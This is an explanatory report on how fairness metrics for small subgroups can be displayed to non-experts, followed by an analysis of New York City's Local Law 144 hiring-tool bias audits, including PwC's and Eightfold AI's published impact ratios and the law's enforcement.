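In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows* (Li and Toxtli-Hernández, 2026), participants without machine learning expertise had ten minutes to build the most accurate model they could from 10,000 US mortgage records. Half saw only performance measures. The other half also saw a warning whenever they selected race, gender or ethnicity, and then a chart of the model's true positive rate (recall) for each group.

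The feedback group used an average of 1.12 of the three sensitive attributes, compared with 2.35 in the group without feedback. The largest gap in true positive rates averaged 4.7 percentage points with feedback and 14.2 without. A randomly chosen participant with feedback would have a smaller gap than one without about 80% of the time (Cliff's delta of −0.60). The groups' ratings of the tool's usability did not differ significantly.

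The researchers recruited 48 people but excluded 14, leaving only 34 in the analysis, 17 in each group. Everyone in the feedback group got both the warning and the chart, so the warning alone could have persuaded people to leave out sensitive attributes. The researchers also measured gaps for only one attribute at a time, so the feedback could have left a gap for a combination of attributes unchanged.

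In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of studies, with 818 non-experts in total, and varied the charts that explain a model's individual loan decisions. Clearer charts made people perceive more bias and trust the models less. Some designs helped people detect bias more accurately (d = 0.22). But the researchers also raised trust slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations, by changing a chart so that the same model seemed less biased, which makes trust a poor measure of how good a fairness display is.

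Information about the amount of data can also affect judgments of fairness. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, told 85 people how accurately models detected cancer in two racial groups and how much training data each group had. When the groups' separate models were equally accurate, people preferred a final system with equal accuracy. When the models differed in accuracy, people rated a system that kept the difference as fairer, especially if the group with more training data had the more accurate model. They seem to have used the amount of data to explain the gap. A user who sees "8 applicants" might likewise treat the small number as an excuse for a low acceptance rate rather than a reason to doubt the rate.

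In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could find a disadvantaged group. They gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard called FairAware, which can combine two attributes. Forty-two of the 70 correctly named the worst-treated group for an attribute they chose. Most of the others gave vague answers, such as "gender" instead of "women", and four named a wrong group. The median result on a test of understanding rose only from 40% before using the dashboard to 43% after, so people can apparently find the worst score on a screen without knowing what it measures.

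Everyone used the same dashboard, so the study cannot show which display works best. In a pilot with five people, users failed to notice messages that a group was too small. The final version hid those groups' results and showed only their size and a "not enough data" label.

### Four ways to show a subgroup

The table shows four possible ways to display the data on foreign women in the loan dataset. The last column lists the mistakes readers are most likely to make with each display, based on the experiments and the arithmetic.

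| Display | What the user sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage alone | 38% | Trusting 3 of 8 as much as 38 of 100 |
| Percentage with count | 38% (38 of 100) | Overlooking the count, or comparing numbers of refusals |
| Percentage with interval | 38% (29% to 48%) | Misjudging overlaps, or exaggerating small gaps in large subgroups |
| Rate plotted against size | A dot at 100 applicants and 38% | Misreading the plot, or treating every outlying dot as discrimination |

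Even an expert cannot work out the size of a subgroup from a percentage, so showing the percentage alone can be rejected without an experiment. Adding the count solves this in principle and takes almost no space. It is much less certain that ordinary users would adjust their conclusions, because users in the FairAware pilot easily missed warnings about small groups.

An interval leaves readers less to work out, because its width shows how little a few decisions can establish. It is most useful for small subgroups and most likely to mislead for very large ones, where a trivial gap can look decisive. For a list of subgroups, the safest choice seems to be to show the count as well and draw the interval on an axis from 0% to 100%.

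The fourth display, often called a funnel plot, shows each subgroup's acceptance rate against its number of applicants, with limits around the overall rate that narrow as subgroups get larger. For the bank's overall rate of 57%, the 95% limits would be about 26% to 88% for 10 applicants, 47% to 67% for 100, and 52% to 62% for 400. Foreign women would be well below the limits, while a subgroup with 3 acceptances out of 10 would be inside them despite its lower rate.

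This makes a funnel plot the most direct way to deal with small subgroups filling both ends of a sorted list. But about one dot in 20 will fall outside the limits by chance, so a plot of hundreds of subgroups needs wider limits. Funnel plots may also be hard to read, since van Berkel and colleagues' participants had trouble with scatterplots, although those plots showed thousands of individuals and a funnel plot might have only 20 dots.

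No published experiment seems to compare these four displays for subgroup acceptance rates. Studies of hospital performance, where funnel plots are common, might come closer. *FairVizARD* (2025) describes a comparison between a fairness visualization and a dashboard of numbers, but for software that matches ride-sharing drivers with passengers.

Researchers could adapt the experiment suggested earlier for testing attribute limits, giving each participant one of the four displays at random. Each participant would also get a different invented loan file with 20 subgroups, so that the result did not depend on one unusual set of numbers. The system's underlying acceptance rate would be 40% for one subgroup of 100 applicants and 60% for all the others, several of which would have only 10 applicants. Participants would choose the subgroup that most needed investigation and earn a bonus if they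 chose the one with the 40% underlying rate.

The main measure would be the share of people who choose correctly. The experiment would need about 600 people per display to detect a difference between 50% and 60% with 80% power, after correcting for all six comparisons between displays. The total would be 2,400, the same number that Hofman and colleagues recruited for each of their experiments. A second task should show two very large subgroups with rates of 59% and 60% and ask how much the system's treatment of them differs, because an interval that helps people with the first task could make their answers to this one worse.

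## Hiring audits published in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, has required employers in the city to publish acceptance rates for subgroups if they use certain automated tools to screen applicants. With most fairness tools, the designer or user decides which attributes to combine, but this law requires the combination of sex with race or ethnicity.

### What an audit must contain

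The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote its detailed rules. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires a new audit by an independent auditor every year. The auditor must calculate selection rates, the hiring term for acceptance rates, in separate tables for sex, for seven categories of race or ethnicity, and for all 14 combinations of the two. The impact ratio is a category's rate divided by the highest rate in the same table, so the three tables can have different reference groups. The employer must post on its website the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for every category, along with the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

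Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but 15% of the men and 5% of the women are in the top tenth. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, but an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would select women at a third of the men's rate.

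The rules leave out age, disability, pregnancy and most other attributes that discrimination law protects, and they recognize only two sexes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying contributed to the law's narrow focus. The law also sets no passing score, and DCWP tells employers that the law does not require any specific action if an audit seems to indicate a disparate impact.

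### The 2% exclusion

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must still publish that category's number of applicants, its rate, and the auditor's reason for excluding it.

A percentage is a poor way to define a small group, as an invented example in DCWP's rules shows. A tool scores 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, so their category has a rate of 75% and an impact ratio of 1. Because they make up 2.4% of the data, the auditor cannot leave them out, even though the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from 30% to 95%.

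The other example has 2,571 applicants. Its three tables contain only one impact ratio below four-fifths, which is 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. They are 0.7% of the data, so the auditor could omit the ratio, and readers would lose little information.

The cutoff does more harm in very large datasets. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) covers a tool that many employers use to match candidates with jobs, and its combined table contains about 14 million assessments. The 2% cutoff would have let the auditor drop any subgroup with fewer than about 279,000 assessments, but the auditor kept all 14. The smallest, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, had 18,789 assessments (0.13% of the total), yet the margin of error for their rate is only about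 0.7 percentage points. A minimum number of people would have separated reliable rates from unreliable ones much better than a minimum share.

### PwC's 2026 audit

The accounting firm PwC (2026) posted an audit that its independent auditor completed on May 21, 2026. The audit used data from 95,715 applications between June 2025 and April 2026, before PwC began using the tool. PwC does not explain whether the recorded passes came from running the tool on these applications or from its earlier screening process, so the rates may not describe the tool's decisions.

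The table gives the nine combinations that PwC published. The last column adds 95% intervals for the selection rates, calculated from PwC's counts.

| Category | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 16,204 | 86.6% | 1.00 | 86.1% to 87.1% |
| Men of two or more races | 2,520 | 86.4% | 1.00 | 85.0% to 87.7% |
| White women | 8,201 | 85.2% | 0.98 | 84.4% to 85.9% |
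| Black men | 4,108 | 84.0% | 0.97 | 82.9% to 85.1% |
| Black women | 2,429 | 81.9% | 0.95 | 80.3% to 83.4% |
| Hispanic men | 4,242 | 81.8% | 0.94 | 80.6% to 82.9% |
| Hispanic women | 2,410 | 77.7% | 0.90 | 76.0% to 79.3% |
| Asian men | 24,043 | 70.4% | 0.81 | 69.8% to 71.0% |
| Asian women | 17,531 | 70.0% | 0.81 | 69.3% to 70.7% |

Rates by race alone would have revealed the largest gap. PwC reports a rate of 70.3% for Asian applicants, against 86.2% for both white applicants and those of two or more races, an impact ratio of 0.81. Rates by sex alone would have shown little difference, since men passed 78.5% of the time and women 76.3%, a ratio of 0.97.

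When race and sex are combined, the gap between men's and women's rates varies by race. It is 4.0 points among Hispanic applicants, 2.1 among Black applicants, 1.4 among white applicants and 0.4 among Asian applicants. Within the same race category, women's rate is on average about 1.2 points below men's, around half of the overall gap of 2.2 points. The rest arises because a larger share of women than men are Asian, and Asian applicants of both sexes have low rates.

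Most of these differences are statistically significant. Hispanic women are the smallest published cell and Asian men the largest, and their intervals are far apart. The gap between Hispanic men and women has an interval of 2.0 to 6.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Black men and women is less certain, with an interval of 0.2 to 4.0 points, and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing the sex gap in four race categories. The difference between Asian men and women could easily be due to chance.

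The four-fifths threshold is hard to apply here despite the large samples. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.808 before rounding, with an interval of roughly 0.799 to 0.817, and it would have fallen below 0.8 if 118 fewer of these 17,531 women had passed. An auditor can be confident that Asian women pass much less often than white men, but less confident that the underlying ratio is above the threshold. Since there is no important difference between a ratio of 0.799 and one of 0.801, this uncertainty is a better argument against relying on the threshold than for or against PwC.

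PwC's published audit omits five of the 14 combinations of sex and race. PwC says it had no data on Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants or on Native American or Alaska Native applicants, which accounts for four of them. The fifth is women of two or more races, whose omission PwC does not explain. Subtracting the men from the total for that race category leaves at most 1,435 women, about 1.7% of the data, so the auditor probably used the exclusion for groups under 2%. The same subtraction gives these women a selection rate of about 86%, which is not alarming, but the rules still require PwC to publish the count, the rate and the reason for the exclusion. PwC also mentions applicants of unknown sex or race without saying how many there were.

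The table does not show why Asian applicants did worse. They may have applied for different jobs, for example, or the tool may have screened out people who needed a visa. If it did, most of the gap would disappear once applicants were divided by citizenship, but citizenship is not one of the two attributes in the law.

### A reversal in Eightfold's results

In Eightfold AI's audit, the smallest impact ratio is 0.962 by sex, 0.938 by race and 0.880 when the two are combined. The combined ratio is still above four-fifths, and the auditor, BABL AI, passed the tool. Eightfold's combined table shows that 62.1% of Asian women scored at or above the median, compared with 64.1% of Asian men, yet the company writes that women scored higher than men "across all race/ethnicity groups". Asian women have the lowest rate of all 14 subgroups, although women do better than men overall. The single-attribute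 tables could not have revealed this reversal.

The audit also departs from the city's definition of a scoring rate by counting people who score exactly the median. Eightfold's tool gives zero to five stars in half-star steps, so many people could score exactly the median. If a fifth of each subgroup did, counting only those above it would lower the rate for Asian women from 62.1% to 42.1% and the highest rate from 70.5% to 50.5%. The impact ratio would fall from 0.88 to 0.83.

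### How many employers published, and what

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

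These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

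Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Their collection covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They looked for 2024 successors to 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The studies used different samples, and the first result is a share of ratios while the second is a share of audits. A complete audit contains 23 ratios, so even if only about 3% of ratios were low, roughly half of all audits could include one.

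Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios only in the tables for race alone or for race and sex combined, not in comparisons of men with women. They do not report how often a low ratio appeared only in the combined table, which would be the best measure of what the combination adds, but anyone could count this from the dataset they published.

The 2% exclusion had a visible effect. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20% of impact ratios because the category was too small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. Missing personal data is a larger problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. They calculated how far this could change a category's rate by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

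lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Eightfold's audit has 23.8 million assessments of people whose sex is known and 75.0 million of people whose sex is unknown. By this calculation, the rate for men could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, though Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such extremes are very unlikely. Across the audits they studied, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 by the same calculation. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones. The 28% figure is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

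In 16% of reports, the audit used test data instead of real decisions, which the rules allow when an employer has too little history of its own. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit will tend to find equal rates whatever the tool does. Employers can also pool their data with that of other companies that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

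### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how DCWP handled complaints. A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Relying on complaints works badly in such cases because applicants don't know about the tool.

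DCWP agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, but the law and its rules do not seem to have changed in 2026. DCWP's official page for the rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still lists the version that took effect in July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a September report on AI regulation, describes the law without mentioning an amendment. The federal plan to rescind the 1978 hiring guidelines would not remove the city's impact ratio, because the city wrote the formula into its own rules.

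The agency has changed more. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More audits may therefore appear in 2027.

### Why only sex and race?

A fixed pair of attributes prevents an employer from choosing whichever combination looks best. It also makes reports easier to compare. For example, Asian women had the lowest rate in both PwC's and Eightfold's audits, which a reader can notice only because both used the same categories. However, auditors have made comparison harder by calculating the impact ratio differently. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible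 when the reference group has the highest rate.

A short list of attributes also keeps the cells fairly large. If the city added five age bands, there would be 70 subgroups. In DCWP's example with 168 applicants, each would contain 2.4 people on average, too few for the rates to be useful. At PwC, however, Hispanic women would average 482 per band, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Cell size is therefore a reason to keep the list short for small employers but not for large ones, and the city could require more combinations as the number of applicants grows.

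Audits that cover only sex and race or ethnicity miss gaps involving any other attribute. Wright and colleagues note that the first federal case over algorithmic bias in hiring, which the EEOC settled in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for that. A vendor could also adjust its tool until all 14 published subgroups had similar rates while older women or disabled Black applicants still had low ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws cover more protected groups and more combinations of them.

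Audits can test for age. Eightfold AI's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) describes an audit of another of the company's tools that voluntarily included it. But testing more attributes requires more personal data, which employers often lack. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026) reports that the auditor used synthetic data for that tool's race and combined tables. A longer list of attributes would achieve little if employers filled the new cells with synthetic data.

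### Reading audits that employers chose to publish

An employer with bad results can avoid publishing them in several ways. It can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, or stop using the tool in New York, as one employer told Wright and colleagues it had done. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) found other employers avoiding such tools altogether. An employer can also commission an audit and keep the results private. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

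Some evidence suggests that employers withhold results. Wright and colleagues found that one company had removed a report with impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. These auditors sell audits and may have seen an unusual set of clients, but they have also seen unpublished reports.

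Published audits are much better evidence of particular gaps than of how common gaps are. An employer has little reason to report a disparity that doesn't exist, so PwC's low rate for Asian applicants should be taken seriously. Researchers can learn almost nothing from favorable audits about employers that posted none. They also cannot conclude that the law has reduced discrimination if ratios improve from one year to the next, because the employers with the worst results may have stopped publishing.

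Even if every employer were audited, the audits could miss a pattern across employers. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of racial disparities in a widely used hiring algorithm. The study warns of "patterns of systemic rejection" when many companies rely on the same software. If one tool rejects a person for every job they apply for, each employer's audit counts only one rejection.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to a public register before using a tool, and that old audits stay available. This would stop companies from quietly replacing or deleting reports. The city would still have to find out for itself which employers use these tools without submitting an audit.
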